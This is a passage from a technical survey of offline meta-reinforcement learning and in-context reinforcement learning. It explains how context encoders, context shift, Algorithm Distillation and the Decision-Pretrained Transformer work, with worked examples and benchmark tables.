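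One cause is that the encoder learns to recognise the behaviour policy instead of the environment. Suppose each log records a robot that walks north and has learned to lean into its own wind. In the west-wind log the robot leans left and drifts slightly east, and in the east-wind log it does the opposite. To tell the logs apart, the encoder can use the drift, which the wind causes, or the lean, which may be easier to detect. If it uses the lean, it will label every log correctly. But if the agent happens to lean left in a new east wind, the encoder outputs "west wind" and the policy leans further left, which reinforces the error. The logs may contain enough evidence to avoid this, for instance in the first steps, when all the robots were still upright. In that case the error comes from the cue the encoder learned, not from MDP ambiguity.

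The other cause is that the agent explores in ways the recorded policies never did. This can make even an encoder that interprets the drift correctly fail. The recorded robots walked steadily because they had practised in their wind, while an agent that doesn't know the wind may stagger or fall. If the logs contain no falls, training has not determined what the encoder outputs after one. Pong and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that a person steered smoothly while recording data. A learned policy may move jerkily and still explore well, but the encoder was trained only on smooth movements.

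### Pushing the logs apart

Li, Yang and Luo (2020), in *FOCAL*, train the encoder separately from the policy, using only distances between embeddings. For two batches of transitions with embeddings $q_i$ and $q_j$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{ij} = \begin{cases} \|q_i - q_j\|^2 & \text{if both come from the same environment,} \\[4pt] \dfrac{\beta}{\|q_i - q_j\|^n + \epsilon} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

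where $\beta$ sets the strength of the repulsion, $n$ is 1 or 2, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

A loss that rewarded large squared distances would not work as well. Take four environments whose embeddings are points on a line from −1 to 1. Placing two at each end gives a total squared distance of 16 over the six pairs, while spacing them evenly gives only 8.9. Maximising squared distance would therefore make pairs of environments indistinguishable. With the inverse square, two embeddings at the same point add $\beta/\epsilon$ to the loss, which is so large that even spacing gives a lower total. On Half-Cheetah-Vel, Li and colleagues found that 86% of pairs of embeddings from different environments were further apart than the average for randomly placed points when they used the inverse-square loss, compared with 51% when they used the squared distance.

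However, the loss is equally low whether the lean or the drift separates the logs. Li and colleagues saw signs of this problem in some ant and walker families, where logs of mixed quality produced better policies than expert logs. They suggest that experts in different environments visit different states and take different actions, which lets the encoder rely on a spurious correlation. Their tests used recorded context from the test environments, where the same correlation usually still holds.

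### Comparing outcomes of the same action

Yuan and Lu (2022), in *Robust Task Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning*, try to make the lean useless as a cue. Their method, CORRO, embeds single transitions and uses a contrastive loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\exp S(z, z')}{\exp S(z, z') + \sum_j \exp S(z, z^*_j)}\right],$$

where $S$ is the cosine similarity, $z$ and $z'$ are embeddings of two transitions from the same log, and the $z^*_j$ are embeddings of "negatives". PAnDR uses a similar loss, but CORRO's negatives have the same state and action as the transition behind $z$. Only the reward and next state differ. If the real transition is "leaned left, drifted east", a negative might be "leaned left, drifted west". The lean can't tell them apart, so the encoder has to use the drift.

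A log from one environment rarely contains the outcome that the same action would have had in another. Yuan and Lu tried three ways of producing the missing outcomes. A separate model fitted to each log predicts poorly for actions missing from that log. A single generative model fitted to all the logs does better if several logs contain similar states and actions. If only one log contains the action, the model reproduces that log's outcome, which can't serve as a negative. When environments differ only in reward, the third method avoids this problem by adding random noise to the recorded reward. After pretraining the transition encoder, CORRO trains a second network alongside the policy to combine the embeddings of a whole context, giving more weight to informative transitions.

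Yuan and Lu sampled 20 training and 20 test environments per family and gave the agent one recorded trajectory as context. The trajectory was recorded in the test environment by an agent trained either there or in a different environment. The second condition tests whether the encoder's output depends on the behaviour policy. The table gives average returns over five runs, with the first condition before each arrow and the second after it. The last column shows results for an encoder trained with true descriptions of the training environments.

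| | Offline PEARL | FOCAL | CORRO | True descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half-Cheetah-Vel | −31 → −243 | −38 → −204 | −34 → −90 | −32 → −32 |
| Ant-Dir | 155 → 142 | 110 → 54 | 157 → 155 | 136 → 132 |
| Point-Robot | −5.4 → −6.7 | −6.1 → −7.3 | −5.2 → −6.4 | −4.9 → −5.8 |
| Walker-Param | 259 → 255 | 225 → 193 | 302 → 284 | 233 → 221 |
| Hopper-Param | 244 → 237 | 196 → 200 | 268 → 268 | 269 → 252 |

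The largest losses are on Half-Cheetah-Vel, where each recorded agent ran at its own target speed, so its speed revealed the target. In the two families with varying physical parameters, all the agents learned to move forward, and their behaviour probably revealed less about the environment.

The last column shows that the Half-Cheetah-Vel logs were good enough, because an encoder trained on the same logs, with descriptions added, lost almost nothing when the context came from other agents. This agrees with Dorfman and colleagues' view that the task family is not ambiguous. CORRO still dropped 56 points on Half-Cheetah-Vel, so its training loss removes only part of the behaviour policy's influence.

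The generated negatives also made little difference on Half-Cheetah-Vel. With other agents' context, CORRO scored −90 using the generative model, −85 using random reward noise, and −98 when Yuan and Lu used ordinary transitions from other logs as negatives. FOCAL still scored −208 when given the same type of contrastive loss on whole trajectories. Most of CORRO's improvement therefore came from applying the loss to single transitions, which contain less information about the policy than a trajectory does.

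In a third condition, a uniformly random policy gathered the context. All the methods did well on Half-Cheetah-Vel, scoring between −35 and −43. The logs included the early training of every agent, when the agents acted almost at random in every environment, so random context resembled some of the training data and gave no information about the policy. On Point-Robot, where a random policy scores about −9 and an optimal one about −5, FOCAL scored −8.6 and CORRO −5.6. None of the three conditions used context that the trained agent gathered itself, and Yuan and Lu left learning to explore for future work.

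### Measuring how much of the embedding is behaviour

CSRO keeps FOCAL's loss and adds a penalty based on mutual information, as Nakhaei, Luck and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, describe it. Its objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CSRO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{FOCAL}} + \lambda\,\hat{I}(Z; s, a),$$

where $\hat{I}$ estimates how much the embedding reveals about the recorded states and actions. An auxiliary network supplies the estimate, as in PAnDR.

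*Towards an Information Theoretic Framework of Context-Based Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts these losses into one account and introduces a method called UNICORN. It splits each transition $X$ into a behaviour part $X_b = (s, a)$ and an outcome part $X_t = (r, s')$. The information in an embedding $Z$ then splits as well:

$$I(Z; X) = I(Z; X_t \mid X_b) + I(Z; X_b).$$

The first term on the right measures how much information the embedding carries about outcomes once the state and action are known, and the second measures how much it carries about behaviour. The goal is a high $I(Z; M)$, where $M$ is the environment. The central theorem shows that $I(Z; M)$ is at least the outcome term and at most the sum of the two terms.

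FOCAL maximizes the sum of the behaviour and outcome terms, so it may increase the behaviour term instead of the outcome term. CORRO holds the state and action fixed and maximizes only the outcome term. CSRO maximizes the sum minus $\lambda$ times the behaviour term.

The leaning robot example shows what these quantities can distinguish. Suppose the two winds are equally common and the drift always reveals the wind. We can then compare an embedding that records the lean with one that records the drift. The values are in bits, where one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question such as "is the wind from the west?"

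| How often the robot leans into the wind | Embedding | Outcome term | Behaviour term | Information about the wind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always | Lean | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always | Drift | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% of the time | Lean | 0 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 90% of the time | Drift | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Half the time | Lean | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Half the time | Drift | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the recorded robots always leaned into the wind, the good and bad embeddings have identical scores, so no loss built from these terms can distinguish them. A few exceptions in the logs are enough to make the scores differ. Policy replaying, which runs every policy in every environment, corresponds to the last two rows and makes this difference as large as possible.

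The table also shows that a penalty on behaviour can be too large. In the 90% case, the correct embedding still shares 0.53 bits with the lean, because the wind and the lean are correlated in the logs. If $\lambda$ is above about 1.9, the correct embedding would score lower under CSRO's combination of terms than a constant embedding, which contains no information.

The lower bound stated by Qian and colleagues can't hold for every embedding. In the last case, suppose the embedding records only whether the robot drifted to the side it leaned towards. Once the lean is known, this reveals the drift exactly, so the outcome term is a full bit, but the embedding alone reveals nothing about the wind. A contrastive loss that pulls together transitions from the same environment would penalize this embedding, because its value keeps changing within one log. This is a reason to combine outcome prediction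 with a contrastive loss.

According to Nakhaei and colleagues, UNICORN trains the encoder with models that predict the reward and next state from the state, the action and the embedding, and one version combines this with a contrastive term. Because the prediction models already receive the action, the embedding doesn't have to describe the action.

### Predicting further ahead

Two methods from 2026 use more demanding predictions. Qian and colleagues call an embedding behaviour-invariant if its outcome term is high and its behaviour term low. Their method, MetaSTAR, compresses each state and the preceding reward into a latent vector. A Transformer reads the sequence of latent vectors and actions and predicts the next latent vector, and a learned query at the end of the sequence gathers the information for the environment embedding. The loss is

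$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MetaSTAR}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{world model}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{FOCAL}},$$

where the first part measures how well the model reconstructs observations, predicts the next latent vector and predicts whether the episode continues.

Neither part directly penalises information about behaviour. Qian and colleagues argue that the FOCAL term reduces it because each log comes from several versions of a policy, and pulling their embeddings together removes the differences between them. This is plausible for differences within a log, but the term does not remove a habit that all the policies in one environment share, such as leaning left in a west wind. It rewards the encoder for using that habit to separate environments. Qian and colleagues report that MetaSTAR adapts better than earlier methods, including with sparse rewards and in environments outside the training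 range.

Nakhaei and colleagues point out that a one-step prediction may miss effects that build up over time. Suppose a weak wind changes the robot's sideways speed by 0.01 per step. After one step, its position is off by 0.01, and ignoring the wind costs a squared error of only 0.0001. After ten steps, the position is off by 0.55, and the squared error is 0.30. Their loss therefore runs the model for $H$ steps on its own predictions:

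$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}} = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h \left( \left\| D(\hat{x}_{t+h}, a_{t+h}, z) - x_{t+h+1} \right\|^2 + \left( R(\hat{x}_{t+h}, a_{t+h}, z) - r_{t+h} \right)^2 \right).$$

Here $x$ is a latent version of the state, $\hat{x}$ is the model's prediction of it, $D$ predicts the next latent state, and $R$ predicts the reward. The method never reconstructs the original state. A model trained only to predict latent states could succeed by mapping every state to the same useless vector, and the reward term helps prevent this.

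They also bound how far a policy's value in the learned model can be from its value in the real environment:

$$\text{error} \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon^R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon^P.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $\epsilon^R$ and $\epsilon^P$ are the errors in rewards and transitions. Each error is the sum of three parts, which come from compressing the state, fitting the model, and using the inferred embedding in place of the true environment. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards up to 1, a transition error of 0.001 allows a value error of 9.9, when the largest possible return is 100. Context shift affects the part that comes from the embedding. Training makes this part small for recorded histories, but the bound depends on its size for the history the agent gathers.

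In their locomotion benchmarks, Nakhaei and colleagues trained on 20 environments per family, with 1,000 trajectories per environment recorded at all stages of an agent's training, from random to nearly expert behaviour. They report better generalisation than with contrastive learning or one-step prediction. However, these datasets are a fairly mild test of context shift, because similar behaviour appears in different environments, which lets an encoder distinguish the effects of the environment from those of the policy that collected the data.

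### Failures that no log contains

A better encoder does not help with episodes unlike any in the logs, and Wang and colleagues prove that an agent can't always avoid such episodes by copying the recorded actions. Their proof uses a simpler version of the arc with a hidden goal. There are $v \geq 3$ equally likely environments, each with one state and $v$ actions, and an episode is a single action. Action $i$ gives a reward of 1 in environment $i$ and 0 in the others. The policy recorded in environment $i$ always takes action $i$, and the agent gets $v$ episodes to adapt.

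Every recorded action earned 1. A new agent that takes any of these actions earns 1 with probability only $1/v$, because it doesn't know which environment it is in. Wang and colleagues call this a transition-reward distribution shift. Formally, it occurs when the same state, belief and action lead to different distributions of rewards and next states in the logs and in deployment:

$$P_{\text{logs}}(r, s' \mid s, b, a) \;\ne\; P_{\text{online}}(r, s' \mid s, b, a).$$

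Because of this shift, the agent soon reaches a belief that never occurs in the logs, such as "not environment 2", and returns estimated from the logs are too high for every policy. With five environments, the estimated return over five episodes is 5. The best possible agent tries the actions in turn until one succeeds, which is equally likely to happen in any of the five episodes, so it earns 3 on average. In general, the gap is at least $(v-1)/2$.

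Wang and colleagues describe this shift and MDP ambiguity as separate problems, but their construction has both, since a single environment that rewards every action would be consistent with all the logs. To separate them, suppose each recorded policy takes its own action 80% of the time and each of the other four 5% of the time. Every action now fails somewhere in the logs, which resolves the ambiguity. The shift remains, because a given action earned a reward in 80% of its recorded uses but will earn one in only 20% of new environments.

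### Keeping only familiar episodes

Wang and colleagues' solution is to trust the logs and ignore new episodes that don't resemble them. In their theory, the agent's belief covers the behaviour policy as well as the environment. With one recorded policy per environment, the update becomes

$$b'(\mathcal{M}_i) \;\propto\; b(\mathcal{M}_i)\;\pi_i(a \mid s)\;p_{\mathcal{M}_i}(r, s' \mid s, a).$$

The factor $\pi_i(a|s)$ is new. Suppose the agent takes action 2 and gets no reward. The weight on environment 2 drops to zero because action 2 would have been rewarded there, and the weights on the others drop to zero because their recorded policies never take action 2. Since no environment is left, the agent discards the episode and keeps its old belief. If action 2 is rewarded, the agent knows it is in environment 2. Wang and colleagues prove that with this filter, estimates from the logs approach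 the true values as the dataset grows, and that an agent using Thompson sampling is likely to produce a familiar episode eventually.

The filter discards what the agent could have learned from its failures. With five environments, an agent that remembers which actions failed needs three tries on average, while one that discards its failures may repeat them and needs five. The agent that discards them also has a 33% chance of failing in all of its first five episodes, and its expected return over those episodes is 2.3, compared with 3 for the other agent. The guarantee covers performance only after the agent has found a familiar episode, so it leaves out the reward lost before then.

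The practical algorithm, IDAQ, adds this filter to an encoder and policy trained with FOCAL:

1. For the first half of its episodes, the agent draws a new embedding from the prior each time and acts on it.
2. It scores how unfamiliar each episode is and keeps the most familiar 20%, or 10% for point robots. With five or ten episodes, that is about one episode.
3. In the second half, it computes the embedding from the episodes it has kept, runs another episode, and adds that one to the context if it is familiar enough.

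Wang and colleagues tried three scores. Two use an ensemble of learned models: one measures the models' prediction errors and the other their disagreement. Disagreement fails in the construction above because every model learns that all actions are rewarded, so their predictions match despite being wrong. The third score is the episode's return. A policy trained on good logs tends to do badly in unfamiliar situations, so a high return suggests a familiar one. On Push, a robot-arm family, filtering by return scored 0.55, by prediction error 0.31 and by disagreement 0.13, while unfiltered FOCAL scored 0.34.

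The main experiments compare context recorded from experts with context the agent gathered itself. They cover 50 robot-arm families from Meta-World, each with 40 training and 10 test environments, and three simpler families. For Meta-World, the agent had ten episodes of 500 steps, and a score of 1 matches the expert's return. All results are averages over six runs.

| | FOCAL, recorded | FOCAL, self-gathered | MACAW, recorded | MACAW, self-gathered | IDAQ, self-gathered |
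| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta-World | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Cheetah-Vel | −156 | −288 | −293 | −234 | −172 |
| Point-Robot | −4.7 | −15.4 | −19.6 | −14.6 | −5.1 |
| Point-Robot, sparse reward | 8.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.8 |

Without expert context, FOCAL's score fell by about a fifth on Meta-World, and its return fell by nine tenths on the sparse point robot. MACAW's Meta-World score fell by almost three quarters. Its inner loop takes gradient steps on the new data, but a few episodes were not enough for those steps to help. BOReL scored 0.04 on Meta-World without the true reward functions it needs for relabelling.

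IDAQ recovered nearly all of FOCAL's loss on the three simpler families. On Meta-World, its average was slightly higher than that of the methods with expert context, though the confidence intervals overlap. But it scored much lower than some of those methods on individual tasks: 0.55 against FOCAL's 0.98 on Push, and 0.20 against MACAW's 0.72 on Pick-Place.

It is less clear that familiarity explains IDAQ's success. Choosing the episode with the highest return is also trial and error, which could help even if every episode were equally familiar. Prediction error measures familiarity more directly, but filtering by it beat unfiltered FOCAL in only three of the seven Meta-World families where Wang and colleagues compared them. However, they also found that episodes with higher returns were closer to the recorded ones, which supports their explanation. All of IDAQ's trials count towards its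 stated budget, unlike PAnDR's selection among candidate policies.

How well the return score works also depends on the logs and the reward. Wang and colleagues note that with logs from random policies, a familiar episode may well have a low return, so the filter would reject it. With a sparse reward, the score can't rank the episodes until one of them reaches the goal. Cutting the first stage from ten to five of the 20 episodes lowered IDAQ's return on the sparse-reward point robot task from 7.8 to 4.0.

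### Practising without rewards

Pong and colleagues address this gap by letting the agent practise, before the test, with context it has gathered itself. To isolate the problem, they first took one trained policy on Ant-Dir and changed only the source of its context. With recorded context, the policy improved during offline training and learned to walk in many directions. With self-gathered context, its returns dropped and it only walked up and to the left. The encoder's output was also much further from the prior with self-gathered context, which suggests that the policy was receiving embeddings unlike those it had trained on.

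This is fairly clean evidence that unfamiliar exploration does harm by itself. The data came from a PEARL agent that had trained in all the environments, and the encoder's data contained only episodes in which that agent acted on guesses drawn from the prior. Those guesses did not depend on the environment, so the encoder had little opportunity to learn to identify the environment from the agent's behaviour.

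Their method, SMAC (semi-supervised meta actor-critic), has two phases. In the offline phase, a PEARL-style encoder, a value function and a policy train on the logs. The policy uses an advantage-weighted loss like MACAW's to stay near the recorded actions. A further network, the reward decoder, learns to predict the reward from the state, the action and the embedding:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} = \sum_{(s,a,r)} \left(r - \hat{r}(s,a,z)\right)^2 + \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z \mid h)\,\|\,p(z)\right),$$

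where $h$ is recorded context and the second term keeps the embeddings close to the prior.

In the online phase, the agent repeats these steps in the training environments, without receiving rewards:

1. Draw an embedding from the prior and run the policy with it.
2. Pick one of the logs and compute an embedding from its recorded context.
3. Use the reward decoder with that embedding to label every step of the new episode, and add the episode to the log.
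4. Train the policy and value function on the enlarged log, drawing the context from it as well.

This is reward relabelling with a learned reward function in place of the true one. The decoder receives only embeddings of recorded context, so context shift does not affect it, but it must generalise to new states and actions. The encoder stays fixed during this phase, so the policy learns to act well on the embeddings the encoder produces from context the policy gathers itself. If the encoder gives two environments the same embedding, practice can't teach the policy to tell them apart. A learned reward also can't correct a next state that came from different dynamics.

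Pong and colleagues tested SMAC on six families of environments: a cheetah, an ant and a humanoid with varying reward, a hopper and a walker with varying physical parameters, and a robot arm that has to push buttons, open drawers or move objects. In the five locomotion families, the logs held only 1,200 transitions per environment, recorded early in training, and the agent had three episodes to adapt. In the robot-arm logs, the robot completed the rewarded task 46% of the time. At test time, the agent gathered its own context.

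Over four runs, SMAC's returns in unseen environments rose during the online phase in all six families and came close to those of a PEARL agent that trained online with true rewards. SMAC outperformed MACAW and BOReL in four families after the offline phase. After the online phase, it outperformed BOReL in all six and MACAW in five. The later comparison gives SMAC an advantage, because the other two methods can't use interaction without rewards and stopped after offline training. Pong and colleagues also note that both were designed for far larger and better datasets.

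The reward decoder did not have to be accurate. In the robot-arm family, where rewards are −1 or 0, its loss was about 0.2 in training environments and 0.25 in test environments. If these figures are mean squared errors, a decoder that always predicted −0.5 would also score 0.25. Pong and colleagues argue that wrong labels do little damage because the agent is learning to adapt to any reward, so a mislabelled episode still provides practice for another environment. The Ant-Dir results support the idea that practice with self-gathered context is what matters. After the online phase, exploration looked much the same as before, but the adapted policy now made the ant walk in many directions, whether the context was recorded or self-gathered.

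The method requires interaction without rewards during meta-training, so it is not purely offline. Such interaction is easy to collect in a video game, but a physical robot can fall while collecting it. Practice in the training environments may also not be enough. In a harder version of the robot-arm family, with eight kinds of behaviour instead of three, it did not improve returns in the test environments. Practising in the test environments, still without rewards, raised returns almost to the level reached by training there with true rewards. Pong and colleagues conclude that the agent needed experience of the new states. An agent limited to a few episodes would have to get that experience within those episodes.

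## Learning to adapt by imitating recorded learning

Mitchell and colleagues trained MACAW on the complete training histories of reinforcement-learning agents, but used them only as a source of transitions. The order of the episodes also carries information, because it shows how a learning algorithm took the agent from beginner to expert. A network that can predict every next action in such a history must also predict this improvement, and it might then improve in the same way in a new environment.

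*A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the term in-context reinforcement learning for agents that perform better as their context grows, while their weights stay fixed. RL² and AMAGO fit this description but learn this ability through live interaction, whereas the methods below learn it from recorded data.

### Algorithm Distillation

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, introduced the idea, known as AD for short. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, the source, trains from scratch in each of many environments, and the researchers save every step of each run. A Transformer then reads stretches of these logs that span several episodes and learns to predict each action from everything before it:

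$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AD}}(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\!\left(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, s_t^{(n)}\right),$$

where $n$ counts the logs and $h$ is the history of states, actions and rewards. This is plain imitation. It involves no value estimates, so false values for unrecorded actions can't build up as they do in offline Q-learning. But the logs must be full learning histories, because a log that starts after the agent has become competent contains no improvement to imitate.

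In a new environment, the network starts with an empty context and chooses each action using the growing record of its own experience. Laskin and colleagues tested it in grid worlds such as Dark Room, where the agent sees only its own coordinates and gets a reward at a hidden goal. In a harder version, the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door. Fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible combinations of key and door positions occurred in training. Another test used images from a 3D maze. The training data consisted of 2,000 logs for the grid worlds and 4,000 for the maze.

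They trained RL² online for a billion steps and treated its final score as a rough upper bound. AD matched it in the grid worlds and came within 13% of it in the maze. As a control, they trained the same network on expert episodes alone, and it failed to learn in most of the environments. When they filled the context with episodes from a half-trained policy in Dark Room, the control stayed at about that policy's level, while AD kept improving until it was nearly optimal. The context also had to be long enough to show improvement. Learning began to appear with about one episode of context and was nearly optimal only with two to four.

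AD learned faster than its source, partly because the source ran many copies of the agent in parallel. Each log holds only one copy's experience, but that copy improved by learning from the experience of all of them. Skipping nine out of ten episodes in a single agent's log had a similar effect, since each remaining episode then reflects ten episodes' worth of progress over the one before it. Even so, the tests ran for 1,000 episodes in the grid worlds and 160 in the maze, far more than VariBAD or PEARL are allowed.

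Learning histories contain some of the evidence that expert logs lack. An agent that ends up walking to cell 4 of the arc probably tried cell 2 early in training, and its log records that cell 2 was empty. This makes MDP ambiguity less likely if the agent explored enough.

### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, kept the imitation but changed the target. Their Decision-Pretrained Transformer, or DPT, receives a set $D$ of transitions from one environment and a separate query state $s$, and predicts the optimal action $a^*$ in that state:

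$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{j} \log M_\theta\!\left(a^* \mid s, D_j\right),$$

where $D_j$ contains the first $j$ transitions. The context can come from any policy, even a random one. The expensive part is the label, because somebody must already have solved every training environment. Labels from agents trained with PPO worked about as well as truly optimal ones in Dark Room.

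In the first experiments, on five-armed bandits, DPT matched Thompson sampling and UCB (upper confidence bound), two standard algorithms designed to explore, though its loss has no exploration term. In another test, the arms' average rewards followed a hidden linear pattern, and the training contexts came from a Thompson sampler that did not use it. DPT still learned to use the pattern and performed nearly as well as an algorithm that was given it in advance.

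In Dark Room, with 80 training goals and 20 new ones, Lee and colleagues gave DPT random episodes with an average return of 1.1 as context, and it achieved a return of 61.5. If the context contained a visit to the goal, DPT went straight there. AD did worse with random data because it had learned to act somewhat better than the policy in its context, rather than optimally. When the agents gathered their own context over 40 episodes, DPT also solved new goals faster than AD.

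DPT explores because of what its loss rewards. The prediction with the lowest loss is the probability that an action is optimal, given the context:

$$M(a \mid s, D) = \sum_{\mathcal{M}} p(\mathcal{M} \mid D)\;\pi^*_{\mathcal{M}}(a \mid s).$$

Drawing an action from this distribution is equivalent to posterior sampling, in which the agent draws an environment from its belief and takes the best action for that environment. Lee and colleagues prove this equivalence under three conditions.

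The network must fit its training distribution exactly. In multi-step problems, it must also take as input the actions it has already taken in the current episode. Otherwise it draws a new guess at every step, and on the arc it might head towards cell 1 and then turn towards cell 5. The tested version omits this input and is described as an approximation.

The remaining condition is that each recorded action depends only on the environment history included in the context. Random actions satisfy this condition, as do the actions of a learning algorithm recorded from its first step. An expert's actions violate it because they reveal which environment the expert is in, and a network that relies on them is vulnerable to context shift. A slice from the middle of a learning history also violates it, because the learner's actions depend on earlier experience outside the slice.

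Posterior sampling also limits what DPT can achieve, because it never searches the arc by visiting its cells in order. RL² can in principle learn to do this, since it is trained directly to maximize return.

### Three arms and fixed weights

The table compares how DPT and AD use the same context in a bandit with three arms, A, B and C. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and the other two do so with probability 0.2. Each arm is equally likely to be the best one. The middle columns give the probabilities that a perfectly trained DPT assigns to the arms. The last column gives the next pull of an AD network that perfectly imitates UCB, which tries each arm once and then prefers arms with a high average reward or few pulls. Ties go to the earlier letter.

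| Context so far | A | B | C | AD's next pull |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 33% | 33% | 33% | A |
| A lost | 11% | 44% | 44% | B |
| A lost, B won | 5% | 76% | 19% | C |
| A lost, B won, C lost | 6% | 89% | 6% | B |
| The same, then B lost twice | 33% | 33% | 33% | A |

Neither model's weights change between rows. DPT's choices follow the belief, so a single win on B is enough to make B the most likely choice. AD imitates UCB, so it pulls C in the third row as UCB would, even though B already looks good. If the source algorithm had explored poorly, AD would have copied that too.

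*Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) places both methods in one framework, in which a context algorithm gathers the data and an expert algorithm supplies the actions to imitate. Both methods differ from RL² in their training signal and from a decision transformer in their training data. A decision transformer learns to predict actions from a desired return and the recent past. A model of this type can follow demonstrations from a new environment, but its training data did not include examples of failed attempts leading to better ones.

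| | Training data | What the network learns to produce | Source of improvement in a new environment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RL² | Live trials | Actions that raise the return of the whole trial | Its own experience |
| AD | Full learning histories | The learner's next action | Its own experience |
| DPT | Any transitions, with optimal actions as labels | The optimal action | Its own experience or a supplied log |
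| Decision transformer with demonstrations | Recorded episodes and their returns | The action that fits the desired return | The demonstrations |

### Adding values to imitation

AD does not always improve steadily. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, observed that one bad episode in Dark Room could lower AD's returns for many episodes afterwards. They interpret in-context learning as a rough policy gradient that is degraded by noisy returns, though they say this equivalence is not proven. A simpler explanation is that AD predicts what a learner with the same history would do next, and a history with a bad episode resembles a beginner's.

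Their method, CV-ICRL, adds a value prediction $v$ to each step and writes it back into the context:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CV}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{AD}} + \lambda \sum_t \left(v_t - \hat{J}_t\right)^2.$$

The first term is AD's loss, with a value attached to each step of the history. In the second term, $\hat{J}_t$ is the average return of the source's policy at that stage of its training, and $\lambda$ weights the prediction error. The prediction therefore labels the learner's progress, and a single unlucky episode shouldn't change it much. Measuring $\hat{J}_t$ took 400,000 extra steps for each family of grid worlds, so this version needs saved policies and access to the training environments as well as the logs.

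Zhang and colleagues counted how often the return fell by at least 5% from one episode to the next. They tested six families of grid worlds, each with 400 training and 20 test environments, and CV-ICRL had fewer such drops than AD in five. In the family where the agent has to unlock a door, drops occurred in 4.9% of episodes with AD and 0.2% with CV-ICRL, and the average return rose from 0.940 to 0.966. The exception was a family with lava, where the rate of drops rose from 3.7% to 5.2%. Training the network to predict values without writing them into the context helped less. Fixing the written value at zero during a test lowered returns in both families where they tried it, which shows that the policy uses the written value.

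*In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) avoids DPT's need for optimal labels by weighting each recorded action according to its estimated advantage, as MACAW does. One environment may have only a few recorded trajectories, so two further Transformers learn across environments to estimate the required values from context.

### One network for many domains

*Vintix* (2025) applied AD to logs from several domains at once. The network corrected its own behaviour on training tasks, but there was only preliminary evidence that it could adapt to changed parameters. *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) switched to DPT, using the actions of trained demonstrators as labels. It trained a network with 928 million parameters on 710 million transitions from 209 tasks in ten domains, including robot arms, driving and the heating of buildings, with another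 46 tasks kept for testing.

Continuous actions required a new output layer, because a network that predicts one bell curve averages conflicting actions such as turning hard left and hard right. Polubarov and colleagues instead use flow matching, which learns to move a random starting point $x_0$ towards the label:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left\| v_\eta(h, x_t, t) - (a^* - x_0)\right\|^2, \qquad x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,a^*,$$

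where $h$ is the Transformer's output and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. Different starting points can end at different actions, so the network can sample left or right.

With 2,500 transitions from a demonstrator as context, the network reached between 78% and 102% of the demonstrator's score on new tasks in four domains. In eight of the ten domains, it did about as well starting from an empty context as it did with demonstrations. It did worse in the other two, which involve new manipulation tasks for robot arms and hands, and Polubarov and colleagues conclude that exploration remains limited.

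In four domains, the network performed nearly as well as the demonstrators on the training tasks from the first episode, which left little room for improvement through adaptation. Larger prompts improved scores on new tasks in only three domains. The network beat Vintix by 4 to 63 percentage points in all three domains with a reported margin, but the data, output layer and training method all changed together, so the gain can't be attributed to DPT alone. Each group of tasks with the same inputs and actions has its own input and output layers, so the network can't transfer to an entirely new kind of robot.

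### Old evidence and costly mistakes

All of this assumes that the environment stays the same while the context grows. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, point out that old context can mislead when the environment changes, so a fixed network must infer which evidence still holds. Suppose arm B in the small bandit has won 20 more times than it has lost, and then A becomes the good arm. Each pull of B now reduces that surplus by 0.6 on average, so DPT needs about 33 more pulls to erase it. Old context is a particular problem for DPT because it treats its context as an unordered set. Vintix II, for example, shuffles the transitions in training, so it can't favour recent ones, and the old ones affect its choices until they drop out of its window. AD uses the order of its context, but its logs come from environments that never changed. Run and Ding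 recommend that researchers report how quickly an agent recovers after a change, since an average return can hide a slow recovery.

Learning by trial and error also means making mistakes, and learning histories are full of them. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, add a cost for each collision or similar event and require the expected cost to stay within a budget $\delta$ in every episode of the trial:

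$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k} G(\tau_k)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[G_c(\tau_k)\right] \le \delta \;\text{ for every episode } k,$$

where $G$ is the return and $G_c$ the total cost. Their method, SCARED, trains online and penalises only the episodes that exceed the budget. The network receives the remaining budget as an input, so a user can make it bolder or more careful without retraining.

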